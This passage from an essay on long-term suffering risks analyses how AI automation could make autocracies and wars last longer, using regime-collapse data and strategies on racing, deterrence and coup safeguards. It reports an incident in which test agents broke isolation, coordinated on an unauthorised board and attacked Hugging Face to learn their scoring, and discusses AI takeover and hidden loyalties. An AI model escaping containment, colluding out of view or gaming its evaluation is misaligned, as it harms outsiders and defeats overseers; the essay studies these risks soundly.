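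In the dispute, officials also argued that Anthropic's restrictions created uncertainty and might lead to systems shutting down during an operation. The appeals court accepted that a model which might not perform a lawful task was a security risk. This is a reasonable worry for a commander in battle. But a machine that reliably carries out lawful operations may also carry out unlawful ones, unless someone has built in a way to tell them apart.

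### Whether models refuse unlawful orders

According to Stanciuc, the court noted that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. This shows that an AI system can refuse its user, but nothing indicates that the requests were unlawful. PJ Media's examples, such as threat assessments and intercepted material describing violence, sound like ordinary intelligence work. Anthropic built a version called Claude Gov to handle more of this work.

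A model that refuses requests because of their subject protects people only when the subject happens to reveal the harm. It might decline to summarise a violent message but still help to plan an illegal round-up if each request looked like routine paperwork. Soldiers facing a crowd can see what they have been told to do, but if one model checks addresses, another assigns vehicles and a third drafts warrants, each might receive only a harmless part of the operation. The models would need information about how their tasks fit together to refuse the whole operation, and the person giving the orders controls much of that information.

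Someone also has to decide what the law requires, and in practice a limit of "any lawful purpose" leaves the first judgement to the government's own lawyers. In the constitutional crises that Davidson and his co-authors describe, a machine's instructions about whose claims to accept would determine whether it restrained the president or helped him.

### Whether automated forces would obey

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to find out how the test scored them. OpenAI did not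 conclude until 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible.

A company with some of the best engineers in the field failed to keep its agents separate, stop them from attacking an outsider, or notice the attack promptly. A government that ran its army with similar systems could not safely assume that it would do better. But the agents were not refusing an order for moral reasons, so this kind of disobedience offers no particular protection to a ruler's victims and could harm more people.

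The comparison with an army is limited because these were software agents in a test, and a gun turret that can only track and fire has far fewer ways to behave unexpectedly. But such narrow machines replace few people. A system that could replace officers and officials would have to interpret vague orders, make plans and coordinate with other systems, the same abilities that made the Hugging Face agents hard to contain. The machines that would most reduce a ruler's dependence on people are therefore also the hardest to control, at least with the methods of 2026.

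Machines also fail differently from soldiers, because robots that run the same software share its flaws and can all fail at once. If each of 10,000 robots had an independent 0.1% chance of disobeying, about ten would disobey and the commander would hardly notice. But if each operation carried a 1% chance that a shared flaw would disable or misdirect the whole force, the chance of at least one such failure in 100 operations would be 63%. A ruler who had dismissed the human army would then have no other force to use.

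Even with reliable machines, a ruler would still depend on the people who can change their software. The ruler might need 20 engineers instead of 20,000 soldiers, and whether an engineer's refusal could stop an atrocity would depend largely on how the system divides authority among them. If each engineer independently has a 90% chance of going along with an atrocity and all 20 must approve it, there is an 88% chance that at least one will refuse and stop it. If any one of them can launch it alone, someone will almost certainly comply. Even if each had only a 10% chance of going along, the ruler would have an 88% chance of finding a willing engineer.

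Rulers may be reluctant to use automated forces that are unreliable, but such forces also make accidental war more likely. If two blocs have automated forces, and each force has a 0.1% chance per year of attacking the other without orders, the chance of at least one such attack over 50 years is about 10%. Reducing each force's yearly chance tenfold would cut that to about 1%, but it would also make the forces more dependable for use at home.

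### Signs that dependence is falling

A count of a country's drones says little about its rulers' independence, because a large fleet may need a large number of pilots and mechanics. A rise in the share of dictators who survive protests is also a poor sign, since it began before such machines were available. Other changes would be more telling:

- **Pay and privileges.** Rulers spend heavily on the guards and officers who could remove them. If a government cut those benefits sharply and nothing happened, it would probably have found another source of security.
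- **Endurance without maintenance.** Armed forces hold exercises, and some of the results become public. Machines that could operate, resupply and repair one another for months would remove the kind of power that CAPSAT had.
- **Authorisation.** A government might drop the requirement for a person to approve each attack, or keep it while giving that person only seconds to decide. The Pentagon's demand for all lawful uses is a weak sign of this, because the law may still require human approval.
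- **Control of the software.** The number of people who must agree before a military system receives new instructions matters more than the number who work on it. A move from several agencies to one office would be a warning even if the force stayed the same size.
- **Suppliers.** A government that can train and run its own advanced models no longer has to care whether a company objects.

The strongest sign that automation had replaced the people a ruler depends on would be a government that kept working after many of its officials had walked out. Insiders have removed more autocrats than popular uprisings have, so a ruler who was no longer threatened by their departure would have lost the main reason to listen to anyone. This sign would come late for anyone trying to act on it, so earlier evidence in budgets, contracts and military rules is more useful.

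## How long could such a regime or war last?

A ruler who no longer needed soldiers, officials or workers would be hard to remove. But the imagined regime of 26 million people would have to last a thousand years to produce even 0.7% of the benchmark used earlier. A war between automated powers would also have to last far longer than any modern war. Records of past regimes and wars show how unusual either would be.

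### How long autocracies have lasted

Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, identified 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the rules that determine which group its leaders come from and who can influence them, so a regime can outlive its ruler. The average ruler stayed in power for about seven years, and the average regime lasted about twice as long.

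In *Regime legitimation, elite cohesion and the durability of autocratic regime types*, Kailitz and Stockemer (2017) found a similar average of 13.7 years. Monarchies lasted 21.6 years, communist regimes 20.3, and military regimes 8.4. These averages are somewhat too low because some regimes were still in power when the data ended in 2009. Kailitz and Stockemer argue that aristocrats and communist officials stay united because they would lose their privileges if the regime fell. Army officers have less to lose, and some military governments end because the officers keep a promise to return power to civilians.

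The yearly risk of collapse is harder to estimate. Geddes and colleagues put it at about 2% for monarchies and 13% for military regimes. Kailitz and Stockemer used two statistical models, the second of which covers fewer years and accounts for repression and elected parliaments. The first gives 3.6% for monarchies and 26.7% for military regimes, while the second gives 1.6% and 4.1%. The exact rates are therefore not very reliable, but none of them is below 1.6%, even for monarchies, the most durable type.

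*Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* (Djuve, Knutsen and Wig, 2018) finds that coups have been the most common way for a regime to end. Its data cover more than 1,900 regimes since 1789, including democracies and colonies. Changes that the rulers themselves directed, such as turning a monarchy into a republic, were almost as common. Wars and popular uprisings ended fewer regimes, and a leader's natural death was the rarest cause recorded.

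A leader's death can change how a regime treats people. Stalin's successors released many prisoners from the Gulag after he died in 1953, and Mao's ended the Cultural Revolution after he died in 1976. The Soviet Communist Party stayed in power until 1991, and the Chinese one still rules. North Korea, which has existed since 1948, is the main exception, having passed power from father to son twice without softening much. Foreign armies ended other totalitarian regimes much sooner. Nazi Germany lasted 12 years, and the Khmer Rouge held Cambodia for less than four.

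The worst treatment has usually ended before the regime did. But misery can outlast a regime, since more than half of the autocracies that fell after 1945 gave way to another autocracy. Researchers disagree about when one regime ends and the next begins. Geddes and colleagues count Iran under the Shahs as a single regime from 1925 to 1979, while Djuve and colleagues divide it at the Anglo-Soviet invasion of 1941 and the coup of 1953. Neither data set measures how long people remain in misery, which is the duration that matters for suffering risks.

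### What a thousand years would require

If a regime has the same chance of collapse every year, its chance of surviving a given number of years is its chance of surviving one year raised to the power of that number. Over long periods, small differences in the yearly risk therefore greatly change the regime's chance of survival.

| Yearly risk of collapse | Chance of lasting 100 years | Chance of lasting 1,000 years | Chance of lasting 10,000 years |
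|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 1 in a million | practically zero | practically zero |
| 2% | 13% | 2 in a billion | practically zero |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

With the yearly risk of collapse that Geddes and colleagues found for monarchies, a regime would have almost no chance of lasting a thousand years. For an even chance, the risk would have to be about 0.07% a year, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate.

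North Korea's survival does not show that such a low rate is possible. If regimes had a 2% chance of ending each year, about one in five would last 78 years, as North Korea's has. Even at 4%, about one in 24 would. People also notice North Korea partly because it survived.

The table may also help explain a disagreement about permanent tyranny. Caplan estimated a 5% chance of a world totalitarian government that lasts at least a thousand years. 80,000 Hours thinks the risk of perpetual totalitarianism is much lower than 5%, because most long-lasting forms would eventually end. A regime with a 0.1% yearly risk of ending could easily last a thousand years, but it would almost certainly be gone within 10,000.

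The risk of a regime breaking down varies from year to year. Djuve and colleagues found that only 1–5% of regimes broke down in any year between 1880 and the First World War, but about 20% did in 1848, when revolutions spread across Europe. The rate was almost as high in the years just after each world war. A regime that faced one year like 1848 every century, and no danger in the other 99, would have an 11% chance of lasting a thousand years. Automation would therefore have to protect a regime during rare crises as well as in ordinary years.

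### Causes of collapse that automation would change

Automation would protect a regime most against military coups and popular uprisings, if machines obeyed reliably and could do the work of both soldiers and striking workers. But removing some causes of collapse does not help a regime much if others remain. Suppose a regime's 2% yearly risk of collapse consists of 0.8% from coups and 0.4% each from uprisings, foreign war and reform by its own leaders. Without coups and uprisings, the yearly risk would be 0.8%, and the chance of lasting a thousand years would be about 1 in 3,000. If the regime also became safe from invasion, the chance would rise to about 2%.

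In this example, reform from above would be the only remaining cause. Machines that obey a ruler would also obey one who decided to free the prisoners. A regime could prevent this by giving an AI the founder's goals and the power to enforce them, but only if the founder's successors, and perhaps the founder, could not overrule the AI.

More violence would not necessarily make a regime safer. In Kailitz and Stockemer's data, each step up a five-step scale of state terror was associated with about 36% higher odds of collapse. This does not show that terror brings regimes down, since rulers in danger may use more of it. Still, the finding suggests that terror has often failed to save regimes, at least when people had to carry it out.

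Geddes and colleagues found that regimes built around one person fell about as often as their rulers did, whereas other autocracies often survived a change of ruler. Machines that took orders from only one person could make a regime similarly dependent on its ruler. The ruler would also have strong reasons to hold on to power, because 69% of leaders who lost power in regimes built around one person faced exile, prison or death, compared with 37% in regimes run by a dominant party. Loyal machines might keep such a ruler in power past the point at which many rulers today run out of soldiers willing to defend them.

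Automation would also create new ways for a regime to fall:

- **Software failure.** Besides the risk that a shared flaw disables the whole army, the regime would have to replace its systems as hardware wore out or rivals improved. If it did so every ten years, and each replacement had a 1% chance of failing to preserve the regime's control, the chance of getting through a thousand years of replacements would be 37%. It could keep the old software instead, but that would leave it vulnerable to anyone with something better.
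- **Takeover by the AI.** A system that could run a government without people could also run it against the ruler's wishes. This might end the regime without ending the suffering, for example if the AI kept the prisons because its goals included guarding them.
- **Splits among the controllers.** Ministers and engineers who share access to the machines might fight over them after the ruler's death. Sole control would avoid that dispute, but losing one person could then leave nobody able to give orders.

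Nobody knows how large these new risks would be, but they matter because even small yearly risks accumulate over a thousand years. Even if automation removed every old cause of collapse, a regime with a 1% chance each year of a machine failure that ended it would have only about a 1 in 23,000 chance of lasting a thousand years.

### How long wars last and why they end

Wars between states are usually short. In *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003), the political scientists James Fearon and David Laitin counted 25 such wars between 1945 and 1999, with a median length of just under three months. The 127 or so civil wars in the same period had a median length of about six years, and some were still going on when the count ended. A few wars have lasted far longer. Karen rebels in Myanmar have fought the government since 1949. The Hundred Years' War between England and France lasted 116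 years, with long truces.

One reason for the difference is that states can stop fighting and keep their armies. Rebels usually have to disarm, and the political scientist Barbara Walter has argued that they often refuse because nothing would then hold the government to its promises. Two automated blocs would be more like states, since each could keep its machines after a ceasefire.

Wars often end because one side can no longer bear the losses. Iran, exhausted after nearly eight years of war with Iraq, accepted a ceasefire in 1988. Other wars end in a clear victory, as World War II did in 1945, or under outside pressure. In 1956 the United States used Britain's financial weakness to make it abandon its attack on Egypt.

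Fighting also gives each side information about the other's strength. On the bargaining account of war, the two sides should settle once they agree on who would probably win. The Korean War shows that such agreement may not be enough to end a war. By mid-1951 the front had stabilized close to where the war began, and negotiations had started. The armistice came two years later, after a long dispute about whether prisoners could refuse to go home and a few months after Stalin's death.

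### Wars fought by machines

Automation would affect exhaustion most directly. An army of 500,000 that loses 10,000 more people a month than it recruits will shrink by half in 25 months. A robot army that loses 10,000 machines a month can keep fighting as long as its factories replace them. Exhaustion would still be possible, but the limit would be electricity, metals, chips and factories instead of population, and each side would try to destroy the other's supply.

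Two well-matched industries would probably not stay matched. If they started equal and one bloc's production grew by 10% a year while the other's grew by 8%, the first bloc's production would be about 2.5 times as large as the other's after 50 years. A machine war could therefore last for generations, but small differences in growth would eventually favour one side unless something protected the weaker one.

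The other reasons wars end could become weaker too. Frequent software updates would make last month's battles less useful for predicting the next one. Outside pressure would have little effect on blocs that made everything they needed, and if the two blocs included all the major powers, no outsider would be strong enough to intervene.

Automation could also make some wars shorter. If a whole robot army shared a flaw, an enemy could exploit it and win in a day. Civil wars might end sooner too, because rebels often survive by hiding in mountains, forests or crowds, where cheap drones could find them.

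A long war would approach an s-risk only if it kept enormous numbers of people, animals or digital minds in misery throughout, for instance under siege or forced labour. Machines that cannot feel could fight over an empty desert for a century and harm almost nobody.

### Ukraine as a test

The war in Ukraine is a partial test of whether machines free armies from human limits. Russia began its full-scale invasion in February 2022, and neither side had won decisively by the end of 2025. By then drones had spread throughout both armies. Ukrainian officials reported that the country made about two million of them in 2024.

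Drones did not replace soldiers in the war between Russia and Ukraine, and both sides remained short of people. In April 2024 Ukraine lowered the age at which it could call men up to fight from 27 to 25. Russia offered volunteers large payments to enlist, and North Korea sent it troops later that year. Both sides still needed infantry and drone crews, and the crews became targets themselves.

Industry also limited both sides. Each attacked the other's energy supply. Ukraine relied on money and weapons from its allies, and both countries used Chinese parts in many of their drones. An outside government could therefore have affected how long either side could fight by cutting off money or components, but it would not have this influence over a self-sufficient automated bloc.

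Drones seem to have made attacking harder in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Vehicles and groups of soldiers near the front were easy to see and hit, so advances were often slow and made by a few soldiers at a time. That may have prolonged the war, but the effect is hard to separate from other causes. Armies reached a similar stalemate on the Western Front in the First World War without drones. Ukraine also feared that Russia would use a ceasefire to prepare another attack, a commitment problem that would exist whatever weapons the two sides had.

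The war so far is evidence that cheap machines can help defenders and contribute to a stalemate, but not that a government can keep fighting without recruits.

### How strong defences could prolong both

Defence dominance would let a weaker power survive for longer by making conquest harder. In the example of the two growing blocs, if a successful attack required three times the defender's strength, the faster-growing bloc would take about 60 years to reach that advantage. If it required ten times the strength, this would take about 125 years. If both blocs eventually stopped growing because they had run out of resources or inventions, the stronger one might never reach the advantage it needed.

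Strong defences do not always prolong fighting. If neither side can gain ground, both have a reason to stop, and they may settle into an armed peace. The war is likely to continue only if it places little burden on the rulers or they want it for some other reason, such as keeping emergency powers. Cheap machines would reduce that burden, so an endless war is more likely with both strong defences and automated production than with either alone.

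Foreign invasion ended Nazi Germany and the Khmer Rouge regime, and strong defences would remove that threat. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns is a suggestive precedent. That regime, which Djuve and colleagues date from 1615, lasted until 1868, helped by the sea around Japan and strict limits on foreign contact. These defences worked until foreigners had both the ships and the interest to overcome them. American warships forced the regime to open its ports in the 1850s, and Japanese opponents overthrew it soon afterwards.

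*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* considers a future in which several powers persist indefinitely and fanatics permanently control part of the universe. In a short online post, Althaus says he has not thought much about the probability that a totalitarian regime will control a significant share of humanity's future. But he puts it considerably higher than the chance Clare gave for one controlling the whole world indefinitely. Defence dominance could allow a regime to keep such a share without having to defeat anyone. But internal splits, faulty software or a ruler's change of heart could still end a regime that is safe from foreign armies.

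### Where history stops being a guide

If a government had automated its police but still relied on human officers and mechanics, its yearly risk of collapse would probably be within the range for past autocracies, so history gives a reasonable forecast for its first few decades. Past data would stop being useful once machines had replaced nearly everyone, because past autocracies depended on people.

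History is also too short to measure the low rates of collapse that matter. To be 95% confident that a type of regime has a yearly risk of collapse below 0.1%, we would need to observe about 3,000 years of such regimes without a collapse. Geddes and colleagues' data set covers 4,587 years of autocratic rule in total, but it includes many collapses and no fully automated states. If ten fully automated states formed tomorrow, collecting enough evidence would take 300 years.

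Holden Karnofsky claims that AI could lead to societies that stay stable for billions of years, but in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"* he calls his main treatment of this claim "pretty hand-wavy" and one of the weakest parts of his argument. Finnveden and his co-authors have since explained in much more detail how a regime could preserve its goals. Their explanation supports the view that very low rates of collapse are physically possible, but it cannot show how often real attempts at lock-in would fail.

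Forecasts for a thousand years depend mostly on whether very durable regimes are possible at all. Suppose someone thinks there is a 90% chance that an automated regime would be about as fragile as past monarchies, with a 2% risk of collapse each year, and a 10% chance that its yearly risk would be only 0.01%. The chance that it lasts a thousand years is then about 9%. Almost all of that comes from the second possibility, so more data on past monarchies would hardly change the estimate.

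The regime's own survival would be better evidence. If the regime lasted a century, the same person should raise the probability that it was the durable kind from 10% to about 45%. Anyone hoping to prevent a thousand-year tyranny would have to act long before then, while the evidence was still weak.

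## One dominant power or several, and which measures would help

Anyone who wants to act early has to decide what kind of world to aim for, and the views described so far conflict on this. People who fear a permanent regime want several powers to survive so that none can impose its rule on everyone. But a singleton would have nobody to fight or threaten, which gives those who fear endless rivalry a reason to prefer one.

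### The case for and against a singleton

A singleton could forbid cruelty everywhere and enforce the ban. Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligent AI is the most likely route to one, since a world government and a worldwide convergence of values both seem unlikely soon. They argue that a superintelligence with humane values should try to become a singleton.

They also give a reason to distrust a world without a singleton. The Anna Karenina principle holds that many things have to go right for a good outcome and that a single failure can spoil it. If ten independent conditions each had a 90% chance of holding, the chance that all ten held would be only 35%. Competition changes societies in ways that nobody chose, so most of those changes would probably be for the worse. But the principle also counts against a singleton, because its designers would have to get many things right too.

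A mistake in a singleton's values would affect everything it controls. Sotala and Gloor describe an AI that gets human values mostly right but gives too much weight to one that later generations would find pointless. In Victorian London, for example, some people opposed anaesthesia in childbirth because it might cause improper sexual dreams, which they considered worse than the pain. An AI that learned its values from such people could preserve avoidable pain throughout a civilisation. Such a near miss could cause more suffering than a complete failure to align the AI.

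A singleton could also do harm by governing too little. In another of their examples, the makers of the first superintelligence tell it to give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. If one in a million of the eight billion owners wanted to torment others, 8,000 worlds would be devoted to torment, and the singleton would protect their owners from interference.

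### The case for and against several powers

Several powers can limit the harm that any one ruler does, provided they can intervene against one another. Baumann, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, worries that strong defences could prevent this. He notes that the balance between attack and defence has changed before. Stone Age raiders could ambush a neighbouring tribe, medieval attackers faced long sieges, and modern weapons probably favour attack again. Between galaxies, distance alone might make attack impractical.

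*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* (Althaus et al.) argues that fanatics could cause astronomical suffering even if they held only 1% of the accessible universe. This is plausible if digital minds can suffer. One estimate is that a single star could support 10^25 minds. At that scale, 1% of one star's minds would reach the benchmark of 3.5 trillion person-years in about a thousandth of a second, while 1% of the people now alive would take almost 44,000 years. Keeping cruel rulers to a small share of the world therefore offers much less protection once civilisation has spread into space.

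Other powers might choose not to stop such a regime even if they could. North Korea's economy is worth only about $30 billion, but its weapons make intervention very dangerous. Many people also object to meddling in other countries, for good reasons such as the history of colonialism. They might be even less willing to fight for digital minds that may not feel anything. Governments have even helped fanatical powers against a common enemy, as the Allies helped Stalin against Hitler. Althaus and his co-authors don't conclude that others should disarm fanatics by any means necessary, since that policy would itself risk war.

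Splitting power among more rulers does not by itself change the expected amount of cruelty. Suppose each ruler independently has a 10% chance of being cruel. With one world ruler, there is a 10% chance that everyone lives under a cruel one. With ten equal powers, there is a 65% chance that at least one ruler is cruel, but cruel rulers still hold 10% of the world on average. If suffering is proportional to the share they hold, the two arrangements are equally bad in expectation. Which is better then depends on how the ten powers treat one another. Several powers would be better if they restrained the cruel ones, but might be worse if they fought and threatened one another.

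One arrangement may also follow the other. Baumann points out that even if a singleton emerges, the powers that existed before it will have shaped it. A singleton that grew out of a bitter arms race could inherit the winning side's secrecy and hatred.

A middle option would leave several powers in place but have them jointly enforce a few rules, such as a ban on torture and on threats to torture. Baumann thinks basic rules of this kind could work even in a divided world. But each power would have to accept inspectors or built-in limits on its machines before its defences became impregnable, because after that nobody else could enforce the rules inside its territory.

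### What forecasters expect

*Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023) is a question on Metaculus, a website that combines many people's predictions. Transformative AI means AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. In October 2024, 54 forecasters put the chance of a singleton at 50%, with a range of 17% to 74%. By November 2025, 59 people had taken part and the figure had fallen to 33%, which leaves 67% for a multipolar world. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* quotes a figure of 74% for a multipolar outcome.

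These numbers are only weak evidence that there will be several powers rather than one. Few people took part, they disagreed widely, and the question is not due to be resolved until 2050. A one in three chance of a singleton is also too large to ignore. Policies therefore have to be tolerable whether one power dominates or several do, and a measure that helps only if one side wins everything is risky.

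### Racing, deterrence and cooperation

Governments could respond to advanced AI by racing to develop it first, threatening to sabotage rivals who get too far ahead, or agreeing on common limits. The table shows what each view implies about these strategies. The entries are inferences, because few proponents of these views have assessed all three.

| Strategy | Fear of permanent rule | Fear of rivalry | Fear of cruel rulers | Fear of neglected minds |
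|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racing for a lead | Harmful, since the winner may face no rivals | Harmful until one side wins | Depends on who wins | Harmful, since there is no time for safeguards |
| Threatening rivals' AI projects | Helpful while nobody can pull ahead | Harmful if a threat fails | Leaves cruel rulers in place | Gives time for research but encourages secrecy |
| Cooperation | Helpful unless someone captures the shared institutions | Helpful if each side can check the other | Helpful if the rules apply inside borders | Helpful if the rules cover digital minds |

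**Racing.** *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) examines the argument that a country should speed up its AI work to build AGI before anyone else. Its proponents usually assume that AGI is feasible soon and that sole control of it will give a country a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to dominate the world. They also assume that a rival's victory would be a disaster and that the rival is racing or soon will be.

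On these assumptions, two countries face a prisoner's dilemma. In the paper's illustration, each gets 3 units if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each country does better by racing whatever its rival does, though both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the payoff from a mutual race to 1 because such a race is more dangerous than its supporters admit. They lower the lone racer's payoff to 3 because coming first may not bring domination.

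With the new payoffs, a country still loses nothing by racing. If its rival holds back, it gets 3 whether or not it races, and if its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The paper's case for holding back therefore depends on each country's choice affecting the other's. Suppose racing makes the rival certain to race, which leaves both with 1. A country that holds back gets 3 if the rival does too and 0 if the rival races, so holding back is better if there is more than a one in three chance that the rival will too. According to the paper, only the order of the payoffs matters, so this threshold is purely illustrative.

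They thought in July 2025 that no real race to AGI was under way, because governments were investing little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and companies were releasing many leading models for anyone to download. If they were right, a country that started racing because it feared a rival could provoke another country into racing. They leave open what a country should do if its rival is certain to race. Holding back might still be better if a mutual race carried such a high risk of extinction that it would be worse than domination by the rival.

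Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if AI development goes twice as fast, safety researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before a more powerful one replaces it. They are answering supporters of racing, who often say that faster progress also helps these researchers because they need advanced systems to study. Safety tests are of little use to a country that won't stop when a system fails them. Teaching AI to obey would not prevent deliberate misuse, a preventive war or the gradual loss of human influence over society.

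Racing could also make nuclear war more likely. AI might find hidden submarines and missiles, autonomous weapons might attack command centres, and faster decisions might leave leaders no time to call each other. A government that merely believed its rival had found its submarines might prepare to launch at the first ambiguous warning.

Even the winner of an AI race might not gain the advantage it wanted. A lead of one generation might not be enough to defeat every opponent, though a lead of 15 might be. A rival can shrink the lead by stealing a trained model or attacking the winner's data centres. An intelligence explosion could widen the lead quickly, but it would also make the winner more likely to lose control of its own AI.

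The case for racing is strongest if the likely alternative is victory by a cruel or fanatical power. But the most fanatical governments are far from the front of AI development, and Althaus and his co-authors describe the government of China, the United States' main rival, as authoritarian but pragmatic. Racing could also change who wins. Forethought's report on coups warns that people who seized power in the leading country might effectively take control of the rest of the world.

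A country that races to stop a more dangerous rival from winning can still raise the overall risk of lasting cruelty. Suppose a victory by country A has a 2% chance of leading to lasting cruelty and a victory by country B has a 10% chance. If each is equally likely to win, the overall chance is 6%. If racing raises A's chance of winning to 70%, the overall chance falls to 4.4%. But if the secrecy and centralisation of the race also raise the chance that A's victory leads to lasting cruelty from 2% to 5%, the overall chance is 6.5%, higher than if A had not raced.

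**Deterrence.** *Superintelligence Strategy* (Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, 2025) proposes a way to stop a race to superintelligence without requiring rivals to trust each other. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum explain it, each major power would threaten to disable any rival project that came close to superintelligence, first through covert sabotage, then through open cyberattacks, and only as a last resort by bombing data centres. Since everyone would expect an attack, nobody would start such a project. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction.

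The plan could give the world time to improve safety methods and negotiate. But bombs and sabotage would not stop researchers from finding better algorithms or engineers from making better chips. Developers might eventually be able to train dangerous systems without huge data centres, or spread the work over many small ones. Rivals would then struggle to find a target. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum therefore think deterrence could slow progress but not halt it permanently.

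Better security would make the plan more dangerous. If a project could resist spies and hackers, its rivals could stop it only with missiles, which they might fire at the wrong place. If one large data centre in 200 hid a forbidden project, and intelligence services identified 90% of these but wrongly accused 2% of the innocent ones, only about 18% of the accused data centres would contain a forbidden project. Inspectors could clear the rest, but governments that allowed inspections would already be cooperating.

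Deterrence also works only if every power knows about the threat and believes it. A government that did not think superintelligence was dangerous might not realise how seriously its rivals took its research. Governments would also want AI that was good at watching, resisting and overpowering their enemies, which could encourage them to build systems that seek power.

The plan would prevent one power from dominating the others, but it would do nothing about how each government treated its own subjects, which is a further drawback for people who worry about s-risks. A ruler could still use AI below the forbidden level for surveillance and policing.

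**Cooperation.** Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer agreements that remove the incentive for reckless development. Governments could require safety tests for advanced systems, or jointly refuse to build AGI until they understood it better. They could also share safety techniques and methods of preventing misuse without agreeing on any limits. Rivals can cooperate on dangerous technology, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they signed several arms control treaties during the Cold War.

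An agreement needs verification, so that each side knows what the other is doing, and enforcement, so that neither side gains by cheating. Suppose a government expects to gain 30 units by cheating and has a 50% chance of being caught. If it keeps the gain even when caught, the penalty has to exceed 60 units to deter it. If successful cheating would let it dominate the world, no later penalty would matter, so inspectors would have to find the project before it succeeded. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge that there are few concrete proposals for enforcement strong enough to prevent such cheating, but they mention severe economic sanctions as a starting point.

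They also concede that if governments cannot agree, racing may seem like one of the few ways to protect themselves. This is a weakness of their argument, since an agreement is hardest to reach when governments have the most to gain by breaking it. Governments therefore have a reason to start negotiating before any of them believes that gain is within reach.

Cooperation could backfire in two ways. An institution strong enough to inspect every data centre and punish every government might become the world government that Caplan fears someone could capture. A weaker agreement might guarantee each government freedom from outside interference. Forethought's report on coups mentions that such treaties could become locked in, which would protect a dictator who had taken over a signatory country. Governments could reduce the first danger by giving the institution power over AI projects but no army.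 They could reduce the second by allowing inspections for forced labour, torture and the mistreatment of digital minds as well as for dangerous weapons.

### Guarding against a takeover from within

Some narrower measures would be useful whether one power or several emerged. Forethought's report recommends that developers train AI systems to follow the law, and to refuse to help anyone evade security or build a secret loyalty into an AI system. Independent groups would try to make the systems break these rules, and auditors would examine the models, their training data and the code used to train them. If the rules worked, AI systems would refuse to help a president arrest the legislature, so the president would have to find people willing to do it.

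Such machines would also reliably enforce cruel laws. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery. Many northerners refused, but a law-abiding robot would have complied. A tyrant who controlled the legislature could make almost anything legal, so AI would also need some limits that no ordinary law could remove. But people would have to decide on those limits in advance, and a mistake could be hard to correct.

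Forethought's report also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and that no single person command enough of it to stage a coup. How well using several suppliers works depends on how much of the force plotters need to control. Suppose each supplier has a 2% chance of hiding a secret loyalty in its machines. With one supplier, plotters have a 2% chance of controlling the whole force. If five suppliers each provide a fifth and act independently, the chance that at least three are compromised is about 1 in 13,000, but the chance that at least one is compromised rises to about 10%. Some past coups needed only a few battalions, and if a fifth of the machines were enough, buying from five suppliers would make a coup about five times as likely.

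Divided control could also turn a quick coup into a civil war between automated forces loyal to different people. To avoid this, each supplier's machines would have to be able to stop the others' but not to take over alone. Forethought's report suggests sharing advanced AI with several independent groups, because those meant to detect a plot would otherwise have weaker tools than the plotters. But each group with access could misuse the AI or let others steal it.

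A leader who already has great power could remove many of these safeguards. Davidson and his co-authors accept this, but think the safeguards would still help. A single official could not remove some of them, such as limits that a company builds into its product. People who have never had a clear opportunity to seize power may also never think seriously about doing so. And before anyone knows who will be in charge, even powerful people have reason to support rules that would protect them from one another.

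Better security for trained models would help prevent cruel or fanatical governments from obtaining them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies are generally thought to reach only level two or three on a widely used five-level security scale. Reaching even level four would probably take much longer than a few months, and only level five would stop the most determined attacks by well-equipped states.

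Securing AI models against theft could also make one country or company too powerful. Theft now helps prevent a leader from getting far ahead, so ending it would make a singleton more likely. According to Forethought's report, security should also constrain a company's own senior executives, who could otherwise use versions of the AI without safeguards. Measures that kept out auditors as well as foreign spies would prevent foreign theft but increase the risk of domestic misuse.

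### Limiting harm between powers and to digital minds

Limits on autonomous weapons would address both capture and accidental war. If a person had to approve each attack, a ruler would still depend on people who could refuse, and a false alarm would be less likely to start a war within seconds. Governments could also keep AI out of nuclear command or limit the number of armed machines that one operator can control.

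A limit on autonomy is harder to check than a limit on missiles, because a software update might turn a drone that waits for approval into one that doesn't. If two equal armies agreed to keep people in control but one secretly prepared such an update for 100,000 drones, it could gain a large advantage overnight over the side that kept its word. A ban might also deprive small countries of cheap defences while large ones kept their conventional armies. Limits on how many machines states have and where they may deploy them would be easier to verify, but would do less to preserve a soldier's chance to refuse an order.

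Research on cooperation between AI systems, including work on surrogate goals, aims to make conflicts less harmful when they cannot be prevented. Sotala and Gloor think that game theory, economics and decision theory could be especially useful against extortion. They also show how a safeguard could invite extortion. If a developer gave an AI a simple fallback goal, such as reducing suffering, in case its more complicated goals failed, other powerful AI systems could try to control it by causing suffering or threatening to.

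One response, taken from Yudkowsky, is never to give an AI a complete description of what people value. If an AI had such a description, a small error might be enough to make it pursue the exact opposite. Withholding the description would also keep the AI from working out which outcomes people consider worse than death, and extortionists would have less to threaten it with. But an AI that knows too little about suffering might cause it by accident, so this method would suit a system with narrow tasks better than one that governed a country full of digital minds.

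Research on bargaining could also do harm. A method that lets AI systems make binding promises would let them make binding threats too, and better negotiation could allow several cruel governments to divide the world peacefully. Researchers could reduce these risks by working first on methods that make threats less harmful and by being more cautious about publishing methods that make threats more believable.

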